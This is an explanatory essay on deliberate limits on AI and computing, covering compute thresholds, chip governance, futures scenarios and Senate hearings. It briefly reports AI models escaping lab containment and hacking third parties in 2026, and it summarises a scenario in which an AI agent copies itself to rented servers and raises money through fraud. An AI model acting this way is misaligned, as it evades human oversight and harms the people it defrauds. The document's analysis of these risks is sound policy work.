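# Deliberate limits on computing and AI: scenarios, positions and the policy debate

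## What counts as a deliberate limit on computing or AI

A deliberate limit on computing or artificial intelligence (AI) is a ceiling that a society chooses even though it could go further. People propose such limits for very different reasons. Some computer scientists worry about energy and raw materials. Other people fear that very capable AI will escape human control. Some leaders of AI companies want more time for safety work, and some residents do not want a data centre (a warehouse of computers) beside their town.

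The computing capacity that proponents of limits want to restrict has so far mostly grown. *Computing Within Limits*, a review article for computer scientists, describes exponential growth in transistors per chip, disk storage and network capacity since the beginning of computing research. Growth in AI has been faster still. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the processing power used to train notable models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

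The definition depends mainly on the word "chooses". In *From planetary to societal boundaries*, Brand, Muraca and colleagues (2021) contrast thresholds in the Earth's own systems, which exist regardless of anyone's preferences, with "societal boundaries", which a society collectively sets for itself. A vote to run fewer servers than a river can cool is a deliberate limit, whereas the river's cooling capacity is a natural threshold. Brand and colleagues also hold that self-limitation gains legitimacy only through a deeply democratic process. That condition concerns which limits deserve support, so a ceiling that a government decreed without a vote would still be deliberate. A deliberate limit can be temporary or indefinite. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on technologies that states left unbuilt, distinguishes delay from restraint, which means indefinitely refraining from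 developing a technology, or at least from deploying it.

### Scarcity, collapse, slumps and safety rules

A society can also end up with less computing than it might have had even though it never chose a limit. Chinese AI researchers work with far less computing power because of American export controls (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Chan attributed the Chinese emphasis on efficient models partly to constraints on compute and capital and partly to the Chinese government's own priorities. The chip shortage is scarcity rather than a limit China chose, because the US government imposed it and China is trying to end it by making its own chips.

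Societal collapse would cut computing more harshly. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter, on whose work *Computing Within Limits* draws, attributed the decline of societies such as the Maya and the Romans to growing complexity whose burdens they could not sustain. Researchers in collapse informatics design technology now, while resources are abundant, for a future when they are scarce. This preparation differs from a deliberate limit, which means settling for less while more is available.

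A market slump can slow the growth of computing without anyone deliberately limiting it. By November 2026 credit markets had grown wary of the sums going into AI infrastructure, according to The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*. If lenders pull back, companies build fewer data centres and computing grows more slowly, but construction can resume when funding becomes available again.

Ordinary safety rules are harder to tell apart from limits, because governments do choose them. China has the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations, including mandatory registration and testing of models, and the Carnegie Endowment judges that they did not dramatically slow innovation. Such rules set conditions for offering a system but don't limit how capable the next one may be. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes the same distinction. If American companies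 held new models back longer for safety tests, the delay "isn't pacing", because capabilities would keep growing inside the companies. Restricting the inputs to development would count as pacing. However, a safety test that no advanced system could pass would work as a ban.

### From chips to capability

In AI, "compute" means processing power. It comes from specialised chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to render images. Companies now install them by the thousand in data centres.

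A single arithmetic operation on such a chip is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A chip's speed, measured in operations per second, is easily confused with the size of a training run, measured in total operations. An American executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025, used both measures. According to Sastry and colleagues, it required developers to report any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and any cluster of chips capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at the speed threshold, running at its full theoretical speed, would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the training threshold.

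During training, computers pass a vast body of text, images or other data through a model and adjust its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. The number of operations this takes depends mainly on how many weights the model has, how much data it learns from and how often the developers reuse that data. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far fewer operations per answer, but the total grows with the number of answers. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most AI compute already went to inference, and cited an Amazon estimate of 90% for its cloud business.

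The balance may be very different inside a frontier company, one that builds the most capable general-purpose systems. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives illustrative figures for a hypothetical company that uses 64% of its compute for research to make its models more capable and only 19% for serving customers.

The distinction between training and running a model has also become a less useful guide to capability. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* recounts that when OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, the company's engineers showed that the model performed better when it had more time, and thus more compute, to reason before answering. A cap on training alone would not prevent developers from improving performance this way.

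Compute is only one input to AI, alongside data, algorithms and the people who combine them. Algorithmic progress means improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind current language models, whose inventors used about as much data and compute as had been available before. Such progress raises the capability that a fixed cap on compute allows. If better methods halve the compute that a given capability requires, a cap of 10²⁶ operations permits a system that would have taken 2 × 10²⁶ under the old methods. ChinaTalk also argues that a laboratory that gave up a large share of its chips would lose less capability than one might expect, because each step up in capability multiplies the compute required.

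AI systems might come to make algorithmic progress themselves through recursive self-improvement, in which they do the research that produces more capable systems, which then do the next round of research better. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, trace the idea to I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s of an "intelligence explosion". Many proposals for limits exist because their proponents fear this loop would advance AI faster than humans could oversee it. The strength of the loop is unsettled. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, see empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but think it is less clear how much that automation would accelerate capabilities.

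### Four things a society can limit

Different proposals would limit the total amount of computing, the construction of data centres, the compute used for training and research, or the capability of the resulting systems.

The broadest limit would apply to total computing, which includes ordinary servers and phones as well as AI. Researchers in the LIMITS community, who design computing for a finite planet, come closest to this position. *Computing Within Limits* describes a cycle in which new services increase demand, demand leads to more infrastructure, and the added capacity allows more services. A ceiling on total computing would break that cycle wherever it started, including in video streaming or online shopping.

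Limits on building data centres work through land, permits and electricity. In *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up*, Rike and Buchanan (2026) count at least 17 outright bans on large data centres approved by voters in the American elections of November 2026, but they still expect a huge amount of new capacity to open in 2027. Companies can also move to places with fewer restrictions, or put faster chips into the data centres they already own. A ceiling on construction therefore slows the growth of computing capacity without capping the total. Some advocates consider slower growth enough. Continuations' blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of additional data centres can be built, arguing that recursive self-improvement depends heavily on massive new capacity.

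A ceiling on training or research compute does not restrict data centers themselves. Treaty proposals usually express it as a maximum number of FLOP in a training run. Larsen and Dean would instead limit the share of a company's compute used for research. In their example, capability research falls from 64% of the company's compute to 19%, serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and safety research also gains, while total compute stays the same.

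Most people who fear advanced AI want to limit its capability. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing by when developers in a jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level. But nobody can tell from a model's design what it will be able to do once trained, so proposals often limit something countable instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, uses thresholds of training compute as a proxy for capability.

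A society can adopt one of these ceilings without the others, and their effects can differ widely. In Larsen and Dean's example, halving the company's chips would restrain capability research less than reallocating them. If the company lost half its chips but kept its priorities, it would still devote 32% of its original total to capability research, compared with 19% if it kept all its chips and reallocated them.

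People who support one kind of limit can oppose another. Fist and colleagues want the United States to prepare to move resources away from the riskiest automated research, but they cite broad bans on new data centres as an example of poorly reasoned policy. Their organisation, the Institute for Progress, proposes a version of pacing that would move compute and talent to safety, new applications and running existing models. Someone concerned about electricity or water use would find little to welcome in that. A ceiling on capability would still let everyone run today's models on as many chips as they could buy. A ceiling on training compute would not cover small specialised models with dangerous abilities, a gap that Sastry and colleagues acknowledge.

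### Why regulators look to chips

To enforce any ceiling, a government needs something it can inspect. Sastry and colleagues compare compute, data, algorithms and talent on four properties: whether an authority can detect the input, restrict access to it and measure it, and whether only a few suppliers control it. They rate compute high on all four properties and none of the other inputs high on any.

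Large clusters of chips are detectable because they fill buildings the size of several football fields and need a lot of power and cooling. Only around 140 data centres of more than about 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Satellite images can reveal most such sites, but not what the chips inside are doing. An owner might hide a facility underground or within another industrial plant, although by early 2024 no one had shown this to work for an AI supercomputer.

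Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can keep others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it, and because a chip working on one task cannot do another at the same time. Published ideas are harder to restrict because they can be copied at almost no cost. In the 1970s, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Chips are also quantifiable. An inspector can count them and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, but nobody can measure a research team's talent this way. These figures describe only the hardware, however, and Sastry and colleagues call even an exact figure for training compute only a high-level proxy for what a model can do.

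Finally, few companies make advanced AI chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the sole producer of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC uses those machines to manufacture the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. These figures date from 2020 to 2024. New suppliers are slow to emerge because the lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, but restricting the supply chain gives those targeted a reason to build their own. When Huawei put a relatively advanced Chinese-made chip into its phones in 2023, critics of the export controls saw this as a sign that the controls were speeding up Chinese independence in chipmaking. Others replied that China had been working towards independence long before the controls.

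Another argument for acting before a model exists is that one copy of a trained model runs on relatively little compute, and thieves can steal the weights. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on deployment alone would not protect against the gravest risks. They argue that authorities must also monitor development, and that compute is the most practical thing to track.

### Pictures of the future and the main camps

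A limit also needs people who can imagine wanting it. Scholars of science and technology study such visions as sociotechnical imaginaries, a term from Sheila Jasanoff. Her 2015 definition, quoted by Oldenburg and Papyshev, is "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". These visions rest on a shared understanding of a social order that advances in science and technology can bring about and that supports those advances. According to Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne in *Shaping the future*, the concept first applied to nations, in 2009, and the later definition widened it. Companies, foundations and environmental groups can also hold imaginaries. According to the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, one person's vision does not qualify until others share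 it and people start working to make it real.

By that standard, the expectation of ever more computing is a strong imaginary, backed by investment plans and research budgets. *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, describes how imagined futures help justify new investment in science and technology. Far fewer institutions support a future of chosen limits, and it is unclear whether that future is an imaginary yet or still a set of proposals.

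Four camps make up most of the debate. The ecological low-technology camp wants computing to fit within the planet's material and energy limits, even where that means building less. The halt camp wants governments to stop AI development above a stated level until stated conditions are met. The pacing camp wants to choose how fast frontier AI advances without necessarily stopping it. Opponents of delay hold that slowing AI would do more harm than good, either by forgoing its benefits or by letting rivals gain ground.

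Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, belongs to the pacing camp. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he has said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting model training, and that President Trump opposes slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins". Some critics do not fit neatly into any of the four camps. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which Oldenburg and Papyshev take as representative of critical AI scholarship, wants people to be able to refuse harmful systems even when they are technically feasible. This means judging particular systems without setting an overall limit.

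In 2026 these positions became practical politics. Capabilities were rising quickly, and AI models inside the laboratories had escaped containment and hacked third parties, which the Center for American Progress, a think tank, treated as a reason for the United States and China to create more time for safety work. In July employees of AI companies published an open letter asking governments to pace frontier AI development. The wider public had other concerns, including jobs, inequality and carbon emissions. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Rike and Buchanan report a November exit poll in which 56% of voters called data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote.

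## How scenario methods represent restraint

Futures studies usually relies on scenarios, which are structured accounts of how the world might develop, such as a description of a country that has stopped building data centres. Its practitioners often sort futures into the possible, the plausible, the probable and the preferable, a scheme known as the futures cone. Tech Policy Press' *Imagining Our AI Future to Inform Today's Policy Discussions* applies this scheme to AI. A scenario about limits on computing could belong to any of these groups, and it is easy to mistake somebody's preference for a prediction.

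### Forecasts, explorations, recommendations and backcasting

A forecast is the writer's best guess. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows AI development month by month to superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, told a Lawfare podcast in August 2026 that at each point the team wrote what it thought was most likely to happen next. A forecast written this way includes a deliberate limit only if the writers expect one, so readers can't infer from its absence whether the limit would work.

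Exploratory scenarios don't assign probabilities to the futures they describe. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, considered attaching likelihoods to its set of AI scenarios but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously and examine the decisions that lead to it. How restraint is represented in such a set depends on whether the builders allow it to vary between scenarios.

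A scenario can recommend a plan by describing how it would unfold. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's second large scenario, governments delay superintelligence by about a decade. Kokotajlo says it assumes the government does what the team advises. Readers can use the scenario to judge what the plan would involve, but it is not evidence that anyone will adopt it.

Backcasting starts from a desired future and works back to the present. *The LIMITS of Time* (Biira and Doğan, 2026) reviewed all 159 papers from the first decade of the LIMITS workshops and found authors rejecting forecasting in favour of backcasting. It cites one group that uses the method for changes over 20 to 100 years. Computing has been growing, so a forecast that extends the trend produces more growth. With backcasting, someone who starts from a world in 2080 that runs on a fixed supply of energy has to work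 out what would have to stop growing, and by when. However, the method does not check whether anyone would agree to those steps.

### Dator's disciplined society

The best-known category for restraint in futures studies was invented by the political scientist Jim Dator at the University of Hawaii. In *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School* (2009), Dator describes collecting images of the future from corporate plans, laws, politicians' statements, science fiction, opinion polls and his own students, and finding that nearly all fit into four categories.

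Jim Dator sorts images of the future into four groups. The largest is "continued growth", which he describes as the official view of all modern governments. "Collapse" ends in extinction or in a lower stage of development. In "transformation", technologies such as AI and genetic engineering turn humanity into something posthuman. In "discipline", the restrained future, a society stops organising itself around growth and turns to survival, fair distribution and some set of fundamental values. Bezold (2009), in *Jim Dator's Alternative Futures and the Path to IAF's Aspirational Futures*, also calls this the "conserver" society.

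Dator describes two ways people arrive at discipline. Some think growth is undesirable because it destroys places and values they would rather keep. Others don't object to growth but think a finite planet cannot sustain it. Only the first group is fully choosing a limit, since the second expects growth to stop anyway and wants to manage the stop. A disciplined society could also organize its life around very different creeds. Dator's examples include *aloha*, Christian charity and Juche, the state ideology of North Korea, so the category doesn't specify how free people in such a society would be.

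Dator insists that none of the four futures is good or bad in itself, and that all four are equally probable in the long run. He doesn't derive the second claim, and it makes more sense as a rule for running a workshop than as an estimate. The rule helps in his workshops, where participants enter one future without having seen the others and are told to accept it and make the best of it before they judge it. In August 2006 his colleagues turned four rooms of a convention centre into four versions of Hawaii in 2050, and led more than 500 residents through two rooms each, for 45 minutes at a time.

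His worked examples are less even-handed than his rule. In an exercise for students at the International Space University, the disciplined future is a loose web of self-sufficient communities, some liberal and some patriarchal, some rural and some urban. This future sounds liveable, but it follows a short, intense dark age of economic, environmental and political collapse, so its inhabitants never chose to forgo anything available to them.

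AI also fits the scheme awkwardly, because Dator associates AI with transformation. A country that banned the most capable AI systems and otherwise kept growing would belong partly to discipline and partly to continued growth. Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) is also hard to classify. Dator's reading list puts it under collapse, presumably for its warnings, although Joy proposed giving up the most dangerous lines of research.

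### Restraint on two maps of AI futures

The physicist Max Tegmark gave a longer list in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. Conn (2017) summarises its 12 outcomes in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. Most of them concern how humans fare once superintelligence exists. According to a summary on Innovation Vista's company blog, superintelligence never arrives, or never spreads, in four of the outcomes that leave humans alive. In "gatekeeper", an AI prevents it. In "egalitarian utopia", nobody has an incentive to build it. In "1984", humans prevent it through a surveillance state, and in "reversion", they do so by deliberately forgetting the technology and returning to a simpler life.

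In Tegmark's list of outcomes, only "1984" and "reversion" involve deliberate limits that humans set and keep. "1984" is a tyranny, and "reversion" gives up modern technology altogether. The attractive outcome, "egalitarian utopia", needs no limit because nobody in it is trying to exceed one. The list has no separate outcome for a treaty with inspectors or a law that a parliament renews every few years. Tegmark put the list to an online vote, as IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0* mentions, and anyone who wanted moderate restraint would have struggled to find an option for it.

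The timescale partly explains why Tegmark's chapter imagines restraint as total surveillance or total forgetting. The chapter covers the next 10,000 years, and a ban that has to hold that long cannot fail even once. A ban meant to last 15 years, while researchers work on safety, could tolerate much weaker enforcement.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses that shorter scale. It comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. The team describes four trajectories and lists about 400 research questions about them.

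In "Off Switch and Halt", countries first build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work (the off switch). They later use it to halt that work until the field has justified confidence that it can continue safely, which might take decades. In the "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. "Light-Touch" continues roughly the present arrangement, with private companies in the lead. Under "Threat of Sabotage", AI advances slowly because each country fears that rivals will attack its projects. The team rates each trajectory on four dangers, including "lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

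| Trajectory in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These judgements come from people who favour the halt, and they presumably rate the risk of war as low because they assume the big powers have agreed to halt. Even so, the map separates outcomes that Tegmark's list combines. AI progress is slow in two of the four trajectories, but only one of these involves an agreement to slow it. The team lists the slow arrival of AI's benefits as a drawback of a halt, which is much milder than a return to farming. It also accepts that a halt carries some risk of dictatorship, though no more than continuing as now and less than a national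 race. MIRI has since drafted a treaty for the halt.

### Changing the past instead of the future

Both maps start from the present. Elina Eriksson and Daniel Pargman proposed to the LIMITS workshop in 2018 that people who want to imagine other kinds of computing should start from an earlier point in history. Pargman's blog post *Using counterfactual history to imagine computing futures (paper)* gives their reasoning. People see exponential growth in both the history of computing and mainstream projections. They can easily reject that trajectory but struggle to describe a credible alternative, because they keep returning to what they know.

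One scenario method is to pick a "point of divergence" in the past, change what happened there and follow the consequences forward. Design fiction, a rival method in which designers portray imaginary products and the world around them, starts from the present. An earlier starting point allows a wider range of outcomes. As an invented example, suppose telephone companies in the 1990s had won the right to charge households for every megabyte. Web pages might have stayed small and video might have stayed on discs, and by now an industry would be good at doing a lot with little data. The example shows that today's heavy data use resulted partly from decisions about prices.

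One weakness of the method is that the writer chooses the point of divergence and can pick one that leads to the result they want. Eriksson and Pargman suggest working with historians of computing to find suitable points. The method also doesn't favor chosen limits over imposed ones, so a writer who wants to depict a deliberate limit has to change a past decision. Eriksson and Pargman mention scarce materials and energy shortages in their abstract, and a past with less oil in the ground would lead to a present with less computing that nobody had chosen.

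### A search for chosen limits in one scenario set

In July 2025, the Centre for Future Generations published *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a set of five scenarios with alternative endings. The Centre explains separately that the team listed 25 factors, cut them to nine and treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gave 512 possible combinations. The team then discarded combinations that looked inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest.

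One of the nine questions is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, adopt a binding agreement that restricts AI models above some threshold. Half of the combinations the team started with therefore include a deliberate limit. The team left public backlash out of the final nine. It defined backlash as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress, and classed it as an earlier cause that makes a treaty more likely. So limits in these stories tend to come from summits and presidents after an accident, rather than from voters.

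In the story "Diplomacy", an AI agent named Nova copies itself to rented servers in late 2027 and collects about $140,000, mostly through fraud. Fear of AI spreads, and in 2029 a fictional company, EthosAI, asks governments to ban models above a certain capability, including those that companies use only internally. The American and Chinese presidents settle for a narrower ban, under which companies may keep developing more capable models but may not release them to the public.

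In the ending "Unstable Pause", this bargain goes badly. Capabilities keep rising out of public view, while outside scientists cannot study the systems they are supposed to make safe. In July 2031 a chief executive urges a new American president to reconsider, the administration permits a twelve-month "controlled pilot", and Beijing does the same within days. Only a restriction on release fails here, so the ending does not prove that pauses in general fail.

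In the other ending, "Licensed Utopia", a treaty caps the capability of the models that licensed companies may develop. Member states review the cap every year and can raise it by a supermajority. The companies pay a 25% tax, which the member states share. Global growth still reaches 7% a year. The scenario depends on some luck, though, because researchers have already found a way to detect deception in AI systems by the time governments sign.

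In "A Bright Winter", the gentlest slow future in the set, AI progress stalls without anyone choosing to restrain it. Good training data runs short, investors lose patience and the largest training run produces disappointing results. AI then spreads as a cheap, ordinary tool, and most people have time to adapt, which is much the same outcome that advocates of a deliberate slowdown promise. In "Diplomacy", people do choose restraint in their private lives. Millions of "AI-refusers" hold gatherings without technology and buy from businesses that guarantee human service.

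### Scenario scrutiny

Scenarios can also be used to test plans. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that anyone with a plan for advanced AI try to write a plausible story in which the plan makes the world better. At every step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing.

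The group expects many plans to break down at this point. A call for "democratic" AI development may contain no further details. A plan to beat China to advanced AI may not cover what happens afterwards. A law that makes developers liable for damage may have no effect when a company must choose between running a system it does not trust and losing its lead. The group caught a mistake of its own this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause, realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist, and revised an earlier chapter to include a crash programme to develop it.

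Passing the test does not make a policy good. The AI Futures Project compares the test to requiring builders to submit a blueprint with each bid, which lets the client reject hopeless bids.

### A ten-year freeze, written out

In a hypothetical example, the US Congress forbids anyone to start building a data centre that draws more than 20 megawatts, from January 2028 to the end of 2037.

Enforcement looks easy at first, because local inspectors issue building permits and utilities control the connection to the grid. During 2027 developers start building everything they can. In 2028 lawyers begin to argue over whether a new data centre includes an extension, a disused factory filled with servers, or five 19-megawatt halls on neighbouring plots with five different owners. Meanwhile the owners of existing centres swap old chips for better ones. If a new generation came every two and a half years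 and did twice the work per unit of electricity, these centres would be doing sixteen times as much computing by the end of the freeze, on the same power supply.

A company that moves its project to Canada or the Gulf escapes the freeze, and the host country gets the investment. The better the freeze works, the scarcer computing becomes and the more a new data centre abroad can earn. Existing owners benefit from the freeze because it bars new competitors, so they will defend it in Congress while lobbying for generous rules on refits. The United States needs other countries to join the freeze to stop projects from moving abroad, but each of those countries would then profit from quitting while the others stayed in.

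Because the law expires in 2037, developers buy land and order chips well before then, and the ten years end with a building boom. The law could also end earlier if a president decides that a rival is pulling ahead and exempts military sites, much as in "Unstable Pause". Congress could replace the date with a condition, as MIRI does for its halt, but then somebody would have to rule on whether the world has met it, and everyone with money at stake would lobby that person.

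How well the freeze works depends on its purpose. It serves a town worried about its water and electricity supply fairly well, because the refitted buildings draw no more power than before and construction in Canada hardly affects the town. It does very little for someone who fears superintelligence, because AI capability keeps rising at home and abroad. The obvious fixes are a register of chips, a cap on what each site may run, and a treaty with inspectors, but with those the policy would no longer be a freeze on construction.

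Vivid details like these are also the method's main hazard. The AI Futures Project warns that people overrate the likelihood of events they can easily picture, and that a writer may grow more confident while remaining confused about whatever the story glossed over. The sixteenfold figure above rests on a made-up rate of progress, but readers may well remember it anyway. A reader also objected, in a comment under the group's post, that some governments act on impulse, so a story in which every state follows its interests may be wrong about how states behave. In a footnote to the post that in effect answers this objection, the group allows for irrational actors but asks the writer to explain why they depart from their interests.

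Writing out a plan can also commit its writers to an order of events too early. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he half regrets having almost nothing important happen in *AI 2040* until the United States and China strike a deal. He now thinks it more realistic for serious domestic rules to come first and make the deal easier.

### Poor, static or tyrannical

Restrained futures look bleak in several of these works. In Tegmark's scenarios, the limits that humans impose take the form of a police state or a retreat from technology. Dator's example emerges from ruins, and the pause in "Diplomacy" does not last. A handful of scenario sets cannot show how common this pattern is, but it is enough to examine where the bleakness comes from.

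A limit logically implies poverty only when it applies to nearly everything. A cap on a society's total energy and materials, for example, rules out some kinds of wealth. If a society limits only the most capable AI, it forgoes whatever that AI would have added, which may be a great deal, but people don't lose anything they already have.

Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) had no stake in the AI debate, which makes their *Projections of Earth's technosphere* a useful check. They wanted to know what signs of technology astronomers might detect on distant planets, so they built ten scenarios for Earth a thousand years from now. To avoid extending present trends, they combined two kinds of economy (scarcity or plenty), four kinds of rule (by one, few, all or none) and two kinds of society (hierarchical or distributed), matched these with technological factors and removed contradictory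 combinations. Three of the ten scenarios are stable with zero growth, two are stable after a collapse, one swings between growth and collapse, and four keep growing. In three scenarios, Earth's atmosphere would look the same to a distant telescope as it did before agriculture, even though the inhabitants have extensive technology. They assign no probabilities, and a stable society has not necessarily chosen its limits. But because they varied politics and economics separately, an end to growth no longer automatically meant poverty or dictatorship.

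The charge that scenarios of restraint are static stems largely from the demands of storytelling. A limit that holds year after year gives writers no events to narrate, so they either depict a world that doesn't change or have the limit fail. "Licensed Utopia" avoids both by letting states adjust the limit and by describing many changes that happen within it.

Tyranny is the outcome of a halt with the best argument behind it. Each loophole in the invented freeze required another inspector, and enforcing a ban becomes more intrusive as the banned thing gets cheaper and easier to hide. MIRI partly concedes this in its own rating. But MIRI rates the national race worse for lock-in in the same table, and a writer who asks how a halt could end in dictatorship should ask the same about the race. Kokotajlo similarly asks people who expect to muddle through without a plan to write out what that would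 look like.

In his instruction sheet, Dator asks groups which of today's problems will have disappeared or become minor, a question dystopias rarely address. A group assigned to 2033 under the freeze might answer that the dispute over the local substation has ended and that renting a server costs more than in Canada.

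## How policy documents and hearings treat limits

A government adopts a limit on AI only if its officials believe they can. Strategies, hearings and official forecasts give some idea of what those officials believe. In these records, a limit counts as a real option if someone with authority names it and weighs it against the alternatives, even if they then reject it.

Several researchers have studied these records using discourse analysis, which involves reading closely for what writers assume, how they argue and what they leave out.

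### Inevitable, but open to steering

In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) read 14 government documents on AI from 2017 to 2021, five from the United States and three each from China, France and Germany. They studied the underlying argument rather than the individual measures, sorting the recurring themes and working out how these formed one story.

Policy documents in all four countries told much the same story. They described AI as a historic force, either a break with everything before it or the latest in a line of great inventions. They then presented it as necessary because of international competition. The German government's high-tech strategy warned that in digitalisation "the fast beat the slow", and the US Defense Department predicted that failure to adopt AI would weaken alliances and lower living standards. Finally, the documents described the future as uncertain,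 which left national leaders a role in shaping it.

Bareis and Katzenbach notice that the last step fits badly with the first, because a president has little to steer if AI sweeps over societies whatever anyone does. The leaders still claimed a choice over the kind of AI their countries would have. Germany stressed manufacturing and ethics, France wanted medicine and clean transport, the Trump administration promised to remove barriers for industry, and the Chinese government expected AI to help keep society stable. None of them raised the question of whether to have less AI. Bareis and Katzenbach quote Julia Powles's complaint that people always try to fix AI systems and "never to use a different system or no system at all".

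However, a national AI strategy is unlikely to contain doubts about AI, because a ministry usually commissions one after deciding that it wants the technology.

Hearings in the US Senate are a fairer test, because the senators had met to consider rules and a pause had already been proposed publicly. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped passages by theme and looked for ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up. Three stood out: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its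 development is inevitable, and that American companies serve American values by building it.

The evidence on inevitability consists of a few statements. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip designer Nvidia, told the senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle" because the algorithms were public and anyone could send software around the world. Senator Cory Booker had used the same metaphor at an earlier hearing. Among the senators Leach quotes, only Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, addressed a pause directly. He said "I don't think it's going to happen" and compared the situation to a gold rush with very few law enforcers.

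Leach takes this to mean that Blumenthal thought legislation could neither slow AI nor meaningfully shape it. The quotation doesn't support so strong a reading. Blumenthal was chairing a series that included hearings called "Rules for Artificial Intelligence" and "Legislating on Artificial Intelligence", which suggests he didn't think rules were hopeless. He did dismiss the pause, but he did so by predicting what people would do, without discussing whether a pause would be a good idea or how Congress might bring one about.

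Two signatories of the open letter, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified at the same hearing. Leach quotes Russell only on the possible value of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, which he put at $14 quadrillion or more. Leach doesn't say whether either man argued for a pause that day. Thematic analysis looks for recurring ideas, so it could easily miss a proposal that one witness made once. Leach also doesn't report how often each view came up. The figures on who spoke need care, because the paper describes industry representatives as ten of sixteen participants although 21 people testified, and its list of witnesses labels Bengio as both academic and industry.

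### Limits for somebody else

Hearing transcripts and strategy documents show what people were willing to say in public, and which ideas they didn't have to defend because everyone involved shared them. They are weaker evidence of what a government will do. During the period of Leach's hearings, the executive order of October 2023 required developers to report their largest training runs. The requirement did not cap the size of those runs, but a government that wanted a cap would need something similar.

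The United States was also restricting China's access to advanced chips. American officials therefore treated computing power as something a government could limit, but only in other countries. The restrictions fit the theme of national rivalry in both studies. They also undercut the genie metaphor, since few people would ration something they thought impossible to contain. But they are trade and security policy, so a researcher who reads AI strategies for their rhetoric will probably not come across them.

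Policy documents may also affect what governments do later. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that once a government has promised an AI future and put money into it, backing out becomes costly and embarrassing. They draw on the sociologists of technology Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, who describe how an option becomes a promise and later a requirement. This process could plausibly make a limit harder to choose each year without anybody arguing against it. Confirming that would require tracking budgets to see which programmes governments cancelled and what the political consequences were. Bareis and Katzenbach study only the documents, and they expect resistance on the way from vision to reality, including patent disputes and the fall of governments.

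### What an omission proves

The Senate's witnesses included the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to Leach, Altman told the senators that OpenAI could either give people and institutions time to learn to deal with the technology, or build a very powerful system in secret and release it all at once. He did not mention the possibility of not building it.

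Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, finds the same gap in two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words) and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (about 10,000). Futures in which AGI arrives at a different pace, Barkett writes, "are not argued against; they simply do not appear". Barkett identifies four moves that the essays share. Both men distance themselves from hype and then make sweeping predictions. They present AGI as the next stage of history, admit to risks without changing the argument that follows, and make their companies look indispensable while hardly mentioning business.

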